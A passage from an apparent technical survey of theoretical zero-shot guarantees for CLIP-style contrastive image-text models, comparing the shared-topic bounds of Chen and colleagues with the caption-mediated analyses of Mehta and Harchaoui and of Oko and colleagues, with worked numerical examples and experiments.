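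Uesaka and colleagues assign each class a set of texts, such as all the prompts that name a dog. They build a linear classifier from the average text embedding of each set, much as prompt averaging does, and add a correction for how common each set is. The classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+2\Delta$. Only $\Delta$, the largest error in the learned log density ratio, concerns contrastive training. The term $\varepsilon_1$ is small if the prompts for a class are as likely to accompany an image as the image is to belong to that class. The term $\varepsilon_2$ is small if, once the class is known, the image has little influence on which of the class's prompts appears.

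Uesaka and colleagues consider both conditions plausible for template prompts like "a photo of a dog", which contain little besides the class name. The condition on $\varepsilon_2$ is easier to accept than the one on $\varepsilon_1$, which depends on what people choose to write about. The caption of a photo of a dog on a pavement is far more likely to mention the dog than the pavement. A model with the exact density ratio would reproduce that bias, whether or not it suits the task.

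The density ratio is also undefined for a prompt that never occurs as a caption. If nobody ever captions an image "a photo of a dog", the score the model gives that sentence has no effect on the population loss. The score then depends on how the text encoder generalizes from the captions in the data to other sentences, and a proof that allows every possible scoring function does not restrict how it does so.

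## Zero-shot guarantees when image and caption share one discrete topic

To turn the density ratio into a statement about classes, one has to say what images and captions have in common. The simplest proposal is that each pair has a single hidden topic $z$, such as "dog on a beach", and that image and caption have nothing else in common. Suppose the topic takes one of $K$ values with frequencies $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and image and caption are conditionally independent given $z$. The density ratio then becomes

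$$r(x,t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(z=k\mid x)\,p(z=k\mid t)}{p_k}.$$

If there are 1,000 equally common topics and every image and caption reveals its topic, the ratio is 1,000 when an image and a text share a topic and 0 otherwise. An optimal score therefore sorts images by topic. Real training doesn't reach the optimum and real scores are bounded, so proving a guarantee requires showing how well the learned scores still sort images by topic.

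### Where the assumption comes from

The assumption is older than CLIP. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, studied pairs of the same kind of data, such as two images or two sentences. In their model, both members of a positive pair are independent draws from one latent class, and negatives are draws from the data as a whole. The later classification task uses the same latent classes, which ties training to the task. Arora and colleagues note a similar model in co-training, a 1998 method that learns from two views of each example and assumes the views are conditionally independent given the label.

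Their main result concerns the mean classifier, which represents each class by the average embedding of its members. Let $q$ be the probability that a negative comes from the same class as the positive pair. With one negative per pair, and with losses scaled so that a tie costs 1,

$$L_{\text{class}}\le\frac{L_{\text{contrast}}-q}{1-q},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the mean classifier's loss, averaged over all tasks with two classes. Contrastive training compares an example with one random member of its own class and one random member of another. Replacing both by their class averages can only lower a convex loss. When the negative comes from the same class, the two averages coincide and the comparison costs at least 1, which is why the formula subtracts $q$.

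Arora and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and formed positive pairs from images of the same class. The mean classifier averaged 92.0% accuracy when choosing between two classes. A linear probe reached 36.9% on all 100 classes at once, a case their theory doesn't cover.

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, kept the conditional independence but dropped the negatives. In their method a network predicts one view from the other under squared error. Applied to an image $x$ and a text vector $t$, the best possible prediction is

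$$\mathbb{E}[t\mid x]=\sum_{k}p(z=k\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[t\mid z=k],$$

a mixture of $K$ average texts, weighted by how probable each topic is given the image. If the averages are linearly independent, a linear map recovers the weights. A linear probe on the prediction therefore suffices to recover the topic probabilities, and the number of labelled examples it needs grows only in proportion to $K$. Lee and colleagues concede that exact conditional independence is "rarely satisfied in practice", and they extend the result to approximate independence with additional hidden variables.

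Both results apply to a classifier built from labelled examples. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023; not the SimCLR group) extended the assumption to image-text pairs and prompts. A topic in their model can specify several objects at once, such as a chair and a table that are present and a car and a train that are absent. Four objects that can each be present or absent allow 16 topics, and twenty allow more than a million.

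$K$ must be finite because, as Chen and colleagues point out, one could otherwise take the caption itself as the shared variable, and conditional independence would hold trivially. But a small $K$ brings back the objection to coarse labels such as "cat". *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) answers a similar objection for image-only training by using finer latent classes, such as a specific type of car. The same answer works for captions, but finer topics are rarer, and the guarantee weakens as the rarest topic becomes less frequent.

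### The completeness condition

Even with well-defined topics, the encoders might be unable to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that some pair of encoders produces a good score $s^*$, with values between −1 and 1. They call this condition completeness and describe it with three numbers:

- **The margin $\gamma$ and the failure probability $\alpha$.** Draw two pairs, $(x,t)$ and $(x',t')$, on different topics. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the score $s^*(x,t)$ exceeds both $s^*(x',t)$ and $s^*(x,t')$ by at least $\gamma$.
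- **The variance $\beta$.** For a given caption, the score varies little between images on the caption's topic: the variance is at most $\beta$ on average. The same holds for a given image and captions on its topic.

With a margin of 0.1, a beach photo that scores 0.4 with its own caption may score at most 0.3 with a caption about a teapot.

This is a strong assumption, because $s^*$ is already a good zero-shot classifier. It scores a caption on the right topic above a caption on a random wrong topic with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The theorem adds that training need not find $s^*$ itself, since any score with nearly as low a loss will also classify well.

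### From a low loss to a low error rate

Suppose training reaches a score $\hat s$ whose population loss, for batches of $N$ pairs, is at most $\varepsilon$ above the loss of $s^*$. Take an image $x$ and, as prompts, one random caption $t_k$ from each of the $K$ topics. Let $t^*$ be the prompt on the image's own topic. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{(\hat s(x,t_k)-\hat s(x,t^*))/\tau}\le\varepsilon'.$$

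The left side is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right prompt. It is the image-to-caption half of the contrastive loss, with one prompt per topic in place of the batch. The right side is

$$\varepsilon'=(C_N+2)\left[\varepsilon+\frac{C M N\alpha}{\tau}+\frac{C(\beta M N)^{1/3}}{\tau}+2N e^{-\gamma/\tau}\right].$$

Here $M$ is the largest size $\hat s$ can have and $C$ is a logarithmic factor. $C_N$ is of order $1/(N p_{\min})$, up to logarithmic factors, where $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest topic.

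A top-$r$ error means that the right prompt is not among the $r$ highest-scoring ones. In that case, at least $r$ wrong prompts score at least as high as the right one. Each of them adds at least 1 to the sum and the right prompt adds exactly 1, so the logarithm is at least $\log(1+r)$. Since the logarithm's average is at most $\varepsilon'$, the top-$r$ error rate is at most $\varepsilon'/\log(1+r)$. The divisor is 0.693 for $r=1$ and 1.79 for $r=5$.

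The proof of the theorem starts by isolating the part of the loss that no score can avoid. If several pairs in a batch share a topic, conditional independence makes their captions interchangeable, so no score can identify which caption belongs to which image. Every score incurs the loss from these ties, and $s^*$ has little other loss. Subtracting this common part shows that confusing different topics can add only a little to the loss of $\hat s$.

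The last step of the proof goes from batches to prompts. A single batch may miss some topics, so the proof combines enough batches that together they probably cover all $K$. The proof needs more batches when the rarest topic is rarer or when each batch is smaller, which accounts for $C_N$.

The theorem also bounds the variance of $\hat s$ between images on one topic, or between captions on one topic, by $16M^2\varepsilon'$. When $\varepsilon'$ is small, a model's score therefore depends almost entirely on the topics of the image and caption. If the topics are as coarse as "dog", the theorem cannot explain how CLIP distinguishes a corgi from a husky.

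### The bound at CLIP's batch size

Chen and colleagues work out a case in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero. The topics are $K$ equally likely vectors of length 1, and the closest two have an inner product of $1-\gamma$. An image and its paired text are each a linear mixture of the same topic vector and their own private factors, and a linear map can undo either mixture. The text vector serves as its own embedding, so training only has to fit a linear image encoder.

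One such encoder removes the private factors completely. Each score is then the inner product of two topic vectors, which is 1 for the same topic and at most $1-\gamma$ for different ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, gradient descent gets within $\varepsilon$ of this encoder's loss. The bound simplifies to

$$\varepsilon'=(C_N+2)\left[\varepsilon+2N e^{-\gamma/\tau}\right],$$

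with $C_N$ of order $K/N$.

The last term comes from the wrong captions in a batch. There are fewer than $N$ of them, and each contributes at most $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ relative to the right caption. The factor of 2 appears because Chen and colleagues add the two directions of the loss instead of averaging them. Their discussion of temperature uses a margin of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.01, so $e^{-\gamma/\tau}=e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. The bound multiplies this by $2N$, which gives about 0.006 for a batch of 64 and about 3 for CLIP's batch of 32,768.

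The next table completes the calculation for 1,000 topics and perfect training ($\varepsilon=0$). It sets the unspecified logarithmic factors to 1, which makes the bound look better than it is.

| Batch size $N$ | $2Ne^{-\gamma/\tau}$ | $C_N+2$ | Bound on top-1 error | Chance that no other pair in the batch shares a given pair's topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.006 | 17.6 | 15% | 94% |
| 1,024 | 0.093 | 2.98 | 40% | 36% |
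| 32,768 | 2.98 | 2.03 | 872% | about $6\times10^{-15}$ |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information at CLIP's batch size. The bound is loose partly because the proof uses the inequality $\log(1+a)\le a$, but keeping the logarithm only lowers the 2.98 to 1.82, which is still far too large.

Chen and colleagues remark that their analysis favours larger batches, because $C_N$ shrinks as $N$ grows. It does shrink, but too slowly to help with this term. Multiplying out gives

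$$\left(\frac{K}{N}+2\right)2Ne^{-\gamma/\tau}=(2K+4N)\,e^{-\gamma/\tau},$$

which only grows with $N$. Larger batches do reduce the multiplier on the training error $\varepsilon$, from 17.6 towards 2 in this example, so the remark is right when training error dominates.

The step from batches to prompts uses only batches in which no other pair shares the given pair's topic. Such batches are common while $N$ is at most about $K$, but at $N = 32{,}768$ they practically never occur (last column of the table), and the stated value of $C_N$ no longer applies.

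Mehta and Harchaoui object that the bound grows with the batch size and may stay above zero even after perfect training on data that match the task. The calculation confirms both points. But *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that, across batch sizes from 1,000 to 32,000, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet drops at the small end. The bound doesn't contradict this finding, because it is only an upper limit on the error, but it can't explain it.

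Whether the theorem is informative about CLIP depends heavily on the margin. At a batch size of 32,768, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.16 brings the term back down to about 0.007. So the theorem could be informative if web data allowed that much separation between almost any two topics. That is hard to believe if the topics are fine enough to make conditional independence plausible, because many of them would then differ in only one object.

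Mehta and Harchaoui also object that the bound does not depend explicitly on prompt quality. The theorem's prompts are random captions from each topic, so prompt quality is not a separate variable. Chen and colleagues extend the result to prompts and images from a shifted distribution, with a top-$r$ error of at most $\sqrt{(D+1)\,\varepsilon'/\log(1+r)}$, where $D$ is the chi-squared distance between the new and old distributions. With $\varepsilon'=0.01$ and $D=1$, the top-1 bound rises from 1.4% to 17%. The extension still does not cover prompts that never occur as captions.

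### Squared error without negatives

Chen and colleagues use the same case study to examine whether image-text training needs negatives at all, a question raised by Lee and colleagues' result. They keep the text vectors fixed and train the image encoder to predict them under squared error. The best encoder outputs the average text vector for the image's topic, which combines the topic vector with the average of the text's private factors. A linear probe can recover the topic from this output, but zero-shot classification with prompts can fail.

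Their counterexample gives each text one private factor with two values. Suppose two thirds of captions are in English and the rest in French, whatever the topic. The image encoder then outputs the sum of the topic vector, two thirds of an "English" vector and one third of a "French" vector. An English prompt's score exceeds that of a French prompt on the same topic by 1/3. Suppose also that the topic vectors for huskies and malamutes have an inner product of 0.9. For a photo of a husky, a French prompt for "husky" scores 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 and an English prompt for "malamute" scores 0.9 + 2/3 = 1.57, so the model classifies the photo as a malamute.

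For a photo of either breed, this combination of prompts has probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The theorem counts only one such close pair of topics, which together make up $2/K$ of the images. The error is therefore at least $4/(9K)$, which Chen and colleagues relax to $1/(3K)$. For 1,000 topics this lower bound is 0.03%, so the theorem allows accuracy as high as 99.97%. But if every topic had a close neighbour, the same calculation would give an error of at least 22% for any $K$.

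However, this error occurs only when the prompts differ in style. If every prompt is in English, the language adds the same amount to every score, and the correct prompt scores highest. Averaging many random captions for each topic also evens out the effect of language. Practitioners already use the same template for every class and often average over several templates, and either practice would remove the error in this example. The theorem still identifies a difference between the two losses, since the good encoder in the contrastive analysis ignores the caption's language, whereas squared error leaves it in the score.

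### The experiment on three million captions

Chen and colleagues also use their theory to modify CLIP. Their analysis guarantees that the right prompt outscores the others by only about $\tau$, even when the data allow a much larger margin $\gamma$. Once the right caption leads by more than the temperature $\tau$, the gradient of the contrastive loss shrinks exponentially and learning nearly stops. They therefore add a regulariser, a term that lowers the loss when positive pairs score higher. In a simplified case where texts have no private factors, they prove that it raises the margin to the order of $\gamma$. For embeddings of length 1, the regulariser equals half the average squared distance between an image's embedding and its caption's, up to a constant.

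They tested this on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a dataset of captioned web images, of which about 2.8 million pairs were still available. Both encoders started from pretrained weights, and each batch held 32 pairs.

| Training objective | Zero-shot accuracy, average of six datasets | Linear probe accuracy, average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 39.20% | 72.75% |
| Contrastive loss plus regulariser | 41.26% | 74.29% |
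| Regulariser alone | 3.47% | 6.51% |

Adding the regulariser improved zero-shot accuracy on five of the six datasets and lowered it on the sixth, a texture dataset. With a different image encoder, the average gain was about one point instead of two. The gains are consistent with the argument about margins, but they do not test the error bound. The runs started at a temperature of 0.07, at which the term $2Ne^{-\gamma/\tau}$ is about 15 for a margin of 0.1 and a batch of 32.

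The bottom row's zero-shot average is printed as 3.47%, but the six accuracies behind it average 4.05%, and random guessing would average 4.04%. Chen and colleagues read this row as support for their theorem that squared error fails at zero-shot transfer. But according to that theorem, a linear probe should still succeed, and here the probe fails almost as badly.

Collapse is a better explanation. In the theorem the text vectors are fixed and differ from topic to topic, so the image encoder has to distinguish the topics to predict the vectors. In the experiment both encoders learn, and without negatives they can reduce the squared distance to zero by mapping every image and every text to the same point. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained two encoders jointly under squared error and saw almost complete collapse, with the embeddings quickly shrinking to a few shared dimensions.

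A fairer test has to prevent collapse, which Kuhn and colleagues did by keeping image embeddings and text embeddings each spread out, and by having each encoder predict the other's output without moving that output towards the prediction. Trained on 12 million pairs, their model was competitive with CLIP in zero-shot classification and linear probing. On about 92 million, it matched CLIP in linear probing but fell behind in zero-shot classification. *Non-Contrastive Learning Meets Language-Image Pre-Training* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) had found the same split with another objective without negatives, which helped representation learning but did poorly at zero-shot recognition. The theorem predicts this pattern, but neither method uses plain squared error against fixed texts, so the cause may be different.

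*Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the theorem's setting. It trained only the image encoder and took the text embeddings from a frozen language model. With the contrastive loss, the model reached 58.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 58.4% for a CLIP model trained on the same data. The paper also tested a loss that only raises the cosine between an image and its own caption, which amounts to squared error for embeddings of length 1. The results were comparable on tests where the model must choose between a correct caption and a subtly altered one by comparing their scores, a task that resembles zero-shot classification with two prompts. However, the frozen text encoder had itself been fine-tuned contrastively on text, so negatives had already helped to separate the captions.

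## Zero-shot guarantees when the caption links image to label

CLIP's training connects images with captions and uses no class labels. Whoever writes the prompts then connects captions with classes. Mehta and Harchaoui base their theory on this two-step route. Because a benchmark photo usually has no caption, they suppose that it has an unseen one, drawn from the captions such a photo would get on the web. They then ask how much a classifier loses by predicting the label through the caption instead of directly from the image.

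### Direct and indirect prediction

Three distributions describe the problem:

- The pre-training distribution $Q(x,t)$ produces the image-text pairs that CLIP trains on.
- The evaluation distribution $P(x,y)$ produces the images and labels $y$ of the task, such as a benchmark.
- The prompt distribution $\rho(y,t)$ pairs each class with the prompts that someone writes for it.

The direct predictor is the true probability of a class given the image, $\eta_\star(x)=P(y\mid x)$. The indirect predictor goes through the caption:

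$$\eta_\rho(x)=\sum_t Q(t\mid x)\,\rho(y\mid t)$$

It averages the class probability that the prompts attach to each caption over all the captions the image might have. Since $Q(t\mid x)$ equals $Q(t)$ times the density ratio, the sum is an average of density ratios. If the classes are equally common and the prompts as a whole have the same distribution as web captions, the class with the highest value is the one whose prompts have the highest average density ratio. CLIP does nearly the same thing, but it averages its scores, which at the optimum are logarithms of density ratios.

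To see when the two predictors agree, bring the unseen caption into the direct one:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,t)$$

This is the tower property of conditional expectation, and it always holds. If image and label are conditionally independent given the caption, then $P(y\mid x,t)=P(y\mid t)$, and the sum matches the indirect predictor term by term if two more conditions hold. A given image must have the same distribution of captions in both settings, so that $P(t\mid x)=Q(t\mid x)$, and the prompts must link captions to classes as the evaluation data do, so that $\rho(y\mid t)=P(y\mid t)$.

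Mehta and Harchaoui assume the condition on $P(t\mid x)$ and measure how far the other two fail. For a single class, their theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big(\eta_\rho-\eta_\star\big)^2\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}_t\,I(x;y\mid t)\;+\;2\,\mathbb{E}_t\big(\rho(y\mid t)-P(y\mid t)\big)^2,$$

with averages over the evaluation distribution. The term with $I(x;y\mid t)$ is the residual dependence, which measures what the image still reveals about the label once the caption is known. The other term is the prompt bias. For a fixed caption, $I(x;y\mid t)$ is the average of

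$$\left(\frac{P(x,y\mid t)}{P(x\mid t)\,P(y\mid t)}-1\right)^2$$

over images and labels drawn independently of each other given that caption.

### An example of each term

Suppose a classifier must tell corgis from huskies, with equally many photos of each. Owners name the breed in 60% of captions and write "our dog" in the other 40%. When the caption names the breed, the photo adds no information about the label, so $I$ is 0. When the caption is "our dog", both breeds are equally likely given the caption alone, but the photo shows which one it is, so $I$ is 1. The residual dependence is therefore 0.4. For a corgi photo, the indirect predictor gives "corgi" a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, while the direct predictor gives 1. The vague captions make the indirect predictor less confident, but it still classifies every photo correctly.

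As an example of prompt bias, suppose the task is to tell birds from building machinery and the prompt for the bird class is "a crane". Then $\rho$ assigns that caption a probability of 1 of meaning a bird. If 20% of the photos would have this caption but only 30% of those show birds, the prompt bias is 0.2 × (1 − 0.3)² = 0.098, assuming the other prompts are accurate. The prompt "a crane, a type of bird" would remove most of this bias.

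The bound is loose. In the corgi example it allows a squared gap of 0.8, and the actual gap is 0.04. The bound is even looser when captions are sometimes wrong. If the photo settles the class, $I(x;y\mid t)$ equals the number of classes that the caption leaves possible, minus one, however improbable those classes are. With two photos and two captions, where one caption in five is wrong, the residual dependence is 1. It would still be 1 if one caption in a thousand were wrong. With 1,000 classes and captions that can be wrong in any way, it would be 999, although no squared gap can exceed 1.

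A smaller quantity appears on the way to the theorem. When the prompts are unbiased, the squared gap is at most

$$\varepsilon_t=\mathbb{E}\big(P(y\mid x,t)-P(y\mid t)\big)^2,$$

the average squared change in the class probability when someone who knows the caption also sees the image. In the two-photo world $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.16 and the actual squared gap is 0.10. With one wrong caption in a thousand, $\varepsilon_t$ falls to 0.001. The conditions in the theorem are the right ones, but $\varepsilon_t$ is a better measure of how badly they fail.

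### How this differs from a label that generates the pair

The shared-topic theories assume that image and caption are conditionally independent given the label, or given a topic that determines it. Mehta and Harchaoui instead assume that image and label are conditionally independent given the caption. Neither condition implies the other.

Suppose captions always name the breed correctly and the task is to tell dogs from cats. The caption determines the label, so the image adds nothing and the residual dependence is zero. But image and caption are strongly dependent given the label "dog", because corgi photos come with corgi captions. In the two-photo world, by contrast, caption errors are independent of the photo once the class is known, so the label explains all the dependence between image and caption. The caption condition fails there because the photo shows the right class even when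 the caption is wrong. Even a perfectly trained model with unbiased prompts gives the right class a probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Mehta and Harchaoui find labels too coarse to serve as the hidden cause. They also object that a theory with the downstream label in that role requires training and evaluation images to have the same distribution, which is unrealistic when the training images come from the internet and the evaluation images from a small benchmark. Their own assumption concerns only the captions a given image would get, so flowers can make up a much larger share of the benchmark than of the web.

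The two-step predictor itself is older. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, studied it for any two views of an example, such as the two halves of a document. They compare it with the best predictor that sees both views, and they need two quantities to be small. One is $\varepsilon_t$. The other, $\varepsilon_x$, is the corresponding change when someone who knows the image also sees the caption. The squared error of the two-step predictor is at most

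$$\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_x}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_t}\big)^2.$$

When both quantities are small, the views are redundant, meaning that either one predicts the label nearly as well as the pair. Tosh and colleagues use this to show that contrastive training helps a linear classifier. They represent an image by its density ratios with $m$ randomly chosen captions and prove that some linear function of these numbers does as well as the two-step predictor, up to an error of order $1/m$. Finding that function requires labelled images rather than prompts, so prompt bias does not enter their result.

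Mehta and Harchaoui do not need $\varepsilon_x$ because they compare the two-step predictor only with the best predictor that uses the image, which is all a classifier gets in practice. If the photo and the caption each determine the class, both $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are zero, so redundancy is exact even though both views are perfectly informative about the label. Mehta and Harchaoui argue that exact redundancy is possible only if neither view is informative about the label, but they rely on a rule from the theory of graphical models that requires every combination of image, caption and label to have some chance of occurring, a condition this example violates.

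### How many pairs and how many prompts

Residual dependence and prompt bias would remain with unlimited data. With $N$ training pairs and $M$ prompts, counted over all classes, there is also estimation error. Mehta and Harchaoui work it out for two kernel methods, a family of estimators with a much more complete statistical theory than neural networks have. One method learns the density ratio and averages it over the prompts. The other learns to predict caption features from images, and separately learns from the prompts which class a caption suggests. The squared errors are, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

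| What the method learns | Error from $N$ pairs | Error from $M$ prompts | Mismatch between prompts and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | $N^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}$ | $M^{-1}$ | $\chi^2(\rho_t\,\|\,Q_t)$ |
| Captions from images, then classes from captions | $N^{-q/(q+1)}$ | $M^{-(2\omega-1)/(2\omega+1)}$ | none |

The exponents $\beta$ and $q$ are at least 1, so the error from pairs falls at a rate between $N^{-1/2}$ and $N^{-1}$. For the method that predicts captions, the rate is faster when captions vary in few ways. It is also faster when images and captions are nearly independent, because there is then little to learn. The exponent $\omega$, which exceeds 1/2, reflects how smoothly the class depends on the caption. The density-ratio method has the better rate in $M$ because averaging over prompts is an easier statistical problem than learning a function from them.

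In practice, the prompts are likely to contribute more error than the image-text pairs. Ignoring constants, the error from pairs is about 0.0003 for 15 million pairs and $\beta=1$, while the error from prompts is $1/M=0.002$ for ten prompts in each of 50 classes.

The drawback of the density-ratio method, the closer of the two to CLIP, is its mismatch term, the chi-squared distance between the distribution of prompts and the distribution of training captions. More data does not reduce this distance. It is infinite if some prompt never occurs as a caption, and it can be enormous even for sensible prompts. Suppose all prompts have the form "a photo of a ...", one web caption in a thousand has this form, and the prompts occur in the same proportions as these captions. The distance is then 999. But in this case the mismatch multiplies the value of every class by the same factor of 1,000, so the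 ranking of the classes does not change. The term matters more for estimated probabilities than for the choice of class.

Getting from these errors to classification accuracy takes two more steps. The first accounts for evaluation images that are distributed differently from the training images. One can either add a penalty for the difference, or assume that the ratio of the two distributions is bounded and multiply the estimation error by that bound. For a benchmark containing only flowers, the added penalty exceeds the largest possible squared error. The second step bounds the classifier's error rate, which exceeds the best possible rate by at most twice the square root of the sum of the squared gaps over classes. For the corgis and huskies, this bound allows 57 percentage points of extra error, but the actual extra error is zero.

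### Experiments on residual dependence and prompts

To test the role of residual dependence, Mehta and Harchaoui simulated a two-class task in which image and caption are both Gaussian vectors. They varied one parameter that changes how the caption relates to the class and to the image, but kept the relation between image and class fixed. This changed the residual dependence without changing the best possible accuracy. As the residual dependence approached zero, the indirect predictor became as accurate as the direct one, and so did encoders trained with CLIP's loss and with VICReg, a method that uses no negatives. Prompt bias could not affect the results because the prompts came from the true distribution. The simulation is good evidence that residual dependence limits real training objectives as well as the idealised predictor, although its data are far simpler than photographs and language.

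Prompt bias is harder to isolate on real data because doing so requires images with both captions and labels. ImageNet-Captions provides them for a subset of ImageNet from the photo site Flickr. Mehta and Harchaoui drew three tasks of 50 classes each and set aside some of the captions as prompts. A prompt for "corgi" was a caption somebody had written for a photo of a corgi, which makes the prompt bias zero by construction. They compared these prompts with a standard set of 18 templates, using three public CLIP models.

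Accuracy overtook that of the templates at about 10 real captions per class and levelled off near 100. For a ResNet-50 model on one of the tasks, the gain was almost 15 percentage points, which is large given that the model itself did not change. This is not quite zero-shot classification, however, since somebody had to know the class of each photo to sort its caption. The gain may also come partly from a smaller mismatch term, not only from lower prompt bias, because that ResNet-50 had been trained on 15 million Flickr photos and real Flickr captions resembled its training text more closely than templates did.

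A language model can write prompts without labelled captions. Mehta and Harchaoui had Llama 3 describe each class and tested the descriptions as prompts on five datasets. Accuracy levelled off at about 20 prompts per class for flowers and aircraft, and at about 60 for textures. On textures, the generated prompts beat templates such as "a photo of a ... texture" by nearly 20 points in top-5 accuracy for two of the models. On Flowers 102, the single standard template, "a photo of a ..., a type of flower", often did better than the generated prompts.

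This fits the split between estimation error and bias. Extra prompts reduce sampling error but not the bias of the prompting method, so once sampling error is small, that bias limits accuracy. A single template with little bias can therefore beat dozens of descriptions with more bias. But the theory did not predict which method would win on which dataset, and the experiment did not measure either method's prompt bias.

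### From excess loss to zero-shot error

The kernel methods don't establish what a low contrastive loss guarantees. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025) answers this question using sufficient statistics, a concept from classical statistics. A summary of some data is a sufficient statistic for an unknown quantity if it keeps all the information the data contain about that quantity. For ten tosses of a coin, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

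Oko and colleagues treat the image embedding as a summary of the image and the caption as the unknown quantity, and they measure how far the embedding falls short:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(t\mid x)\,\|\,p(t\mid f(x))\big)=I(x;t)-I(f(x);t)$$

An encoder's loss here is the information about the caption that it discards, and the encoder is $\varepsilon$-sufficient if this loss is at most $\varepsilon$. In the two-photo world, an encoder that maps both photos to the same point loses all 0.193 nats, while one that maps them to different points loses nothing.

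The sufficiency of a score $s$ can be measured too. The model's scores imply a distribution of captions for each image and of images for each caption, and $\mathrm{Suff}(s)$ is the sum of their average divergences from the true distributions. The population loss averages the same two divergences, so $\mathrm{Suff}(s)$ is twice the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Since $\mathrm{Suff}(s)$ is also at least $\mathrm{Suff}(f)+\mathrm{Suff}(g)$, a loss close to its minimum guarantees that both encoders are nearly sufficient.

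Training compares each caption with finitely many others. For $K$ candidates, Oko and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{Suff}(s)\le\Big(1+\frac{C}{K}\Big)\times\text{excess loss}.$$

Because the correction multiplies the excess loss, a score that exactly minimises the loss is sufficient even with two candidates, whereas the bound of Chen and colleagues can stay positive in that case. The constant $C$ grows as a power of $c$, where all density ratios and all values of $e^{s/\tau}$ are assumed to lie between $1/c$ and $c$. This assumption excludes pairs that never occur together. At CLIP's lowest temperature $c$ would have to be $e^{100}$, so the correction could be large at realistic batch sizes.

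For zero-shot classification, Oko and colleagues assume that image and label are conditionally independent given the caption. Their classifier draws $M$ real captions for each class and gives class $y$ a probability proportional to

$$P(y)\cdot\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s(x,t_j)/\tau}.$$

Unlike CLIP, it averages the exponentials of the scores and takes the frequency of each class into account. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of prompts,

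$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(y\mid x)\big)\le\mathrm{Suff}(s)+\frac{C\log(2/\delta)}{M}.$$

With unlimited prompts, the classifier converts the model's caption distribution for an image into class probabilities through $P(y\mid t)$. Under the independence assumption, the same conversion turns the true caption distribution into the true class probabilities. Applying the same conversion to two distributions can never increase the divergence between them (the data-processing inequality), so the error in the class probabilities is at most the error in the caption distribution.

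By a standard inequality, if the divergence is at most $D$, choosing the most probable class gives an error rate at most $\sqrt{2D}$ above that of the best possible classifier. A divergence of 0.02 nats thus allows up to 20 percentage points of extra error, so the guarantee is strong only very close to the minimum. Li and colleagues' bound for retrieval has the same square root.

As Mehta and Harchaoui point out, Oko and colleagues set both residual dependence and prompt bias to zero. Each theory bounds errors that the other leaves out:

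| Source of error | Mehta and Harchaoui | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The image says more about the label than the caption does | Residual dependence | Assumed to be zero |
| Prompts misrepresent which class a caption suggests | Prompt bias | Zero, because prompts are real captions of each class |
| The same image would get different captions in training and evaluation | Assumed to be zero | Assumed to be zero |
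| Evaluation images are distributed differently from training images | Separate term | Assumed to be zero |
| The contrastive loss is above its minimum | Outside the theorems, which concern kernel methods | Bounded through $\mathrm{Suff}(s)$ |

The two approaches can be partly combined. Tosh and colleagues bound the error in a learned density ratio by the excess contrastive loss, and Mehta and Harchaoui note that such a bound can replace their kernel estimate. Even at zero excess loss, there would still be a gap like the one in the two-photo world, where the perfectly trained model reaches only 68% confidence.

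Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, also apply sufficiency to SimCLR, which trains on images alone and uses a second altered copy of the image in place of the caption. They show that one can define sufficiency equally well as lost information, as excess contrastive loss or as a divergence between conditional distributions, and they extend it beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a predictor built on the embeddings, the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{Suff}(f)}+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much the alterations change the right answer. For example, distorting the colours adds little to $\epsilon$ when the task is to recognise dogs, but makes it large when the task is to tell red roses from yellow ones.

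### A tree model of images and captions

So far nothing guarantees that a network of reasonable size, trained on a reasonable number of pairs, can get near the minimum of the loss. For arbitrary distributions, the number of pairs needed can grow exponentially with the number of pixels and words. Oko and colleagues therefore also assume that the images and text are generated by a Joint Generative Hierarchical Model.

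The model consists of two trees that share a root, which might stand for "dog on a beach". In the image tree, the root's children could be the dog, the sand and the sea. The dog's children could be parts such as its head and legs, and the leaves of the tree are the pixels. In the text tree, the root's children might be the subject and the place, and the leaves are the words. Each variable takes one of $S$ values, and each child depends only on its parent. Image and caption share only the root, so they are conditionally independent given it. The root is a discrete topic like the one Chen and colleagues assume, and the model adds a structure for everything below it.

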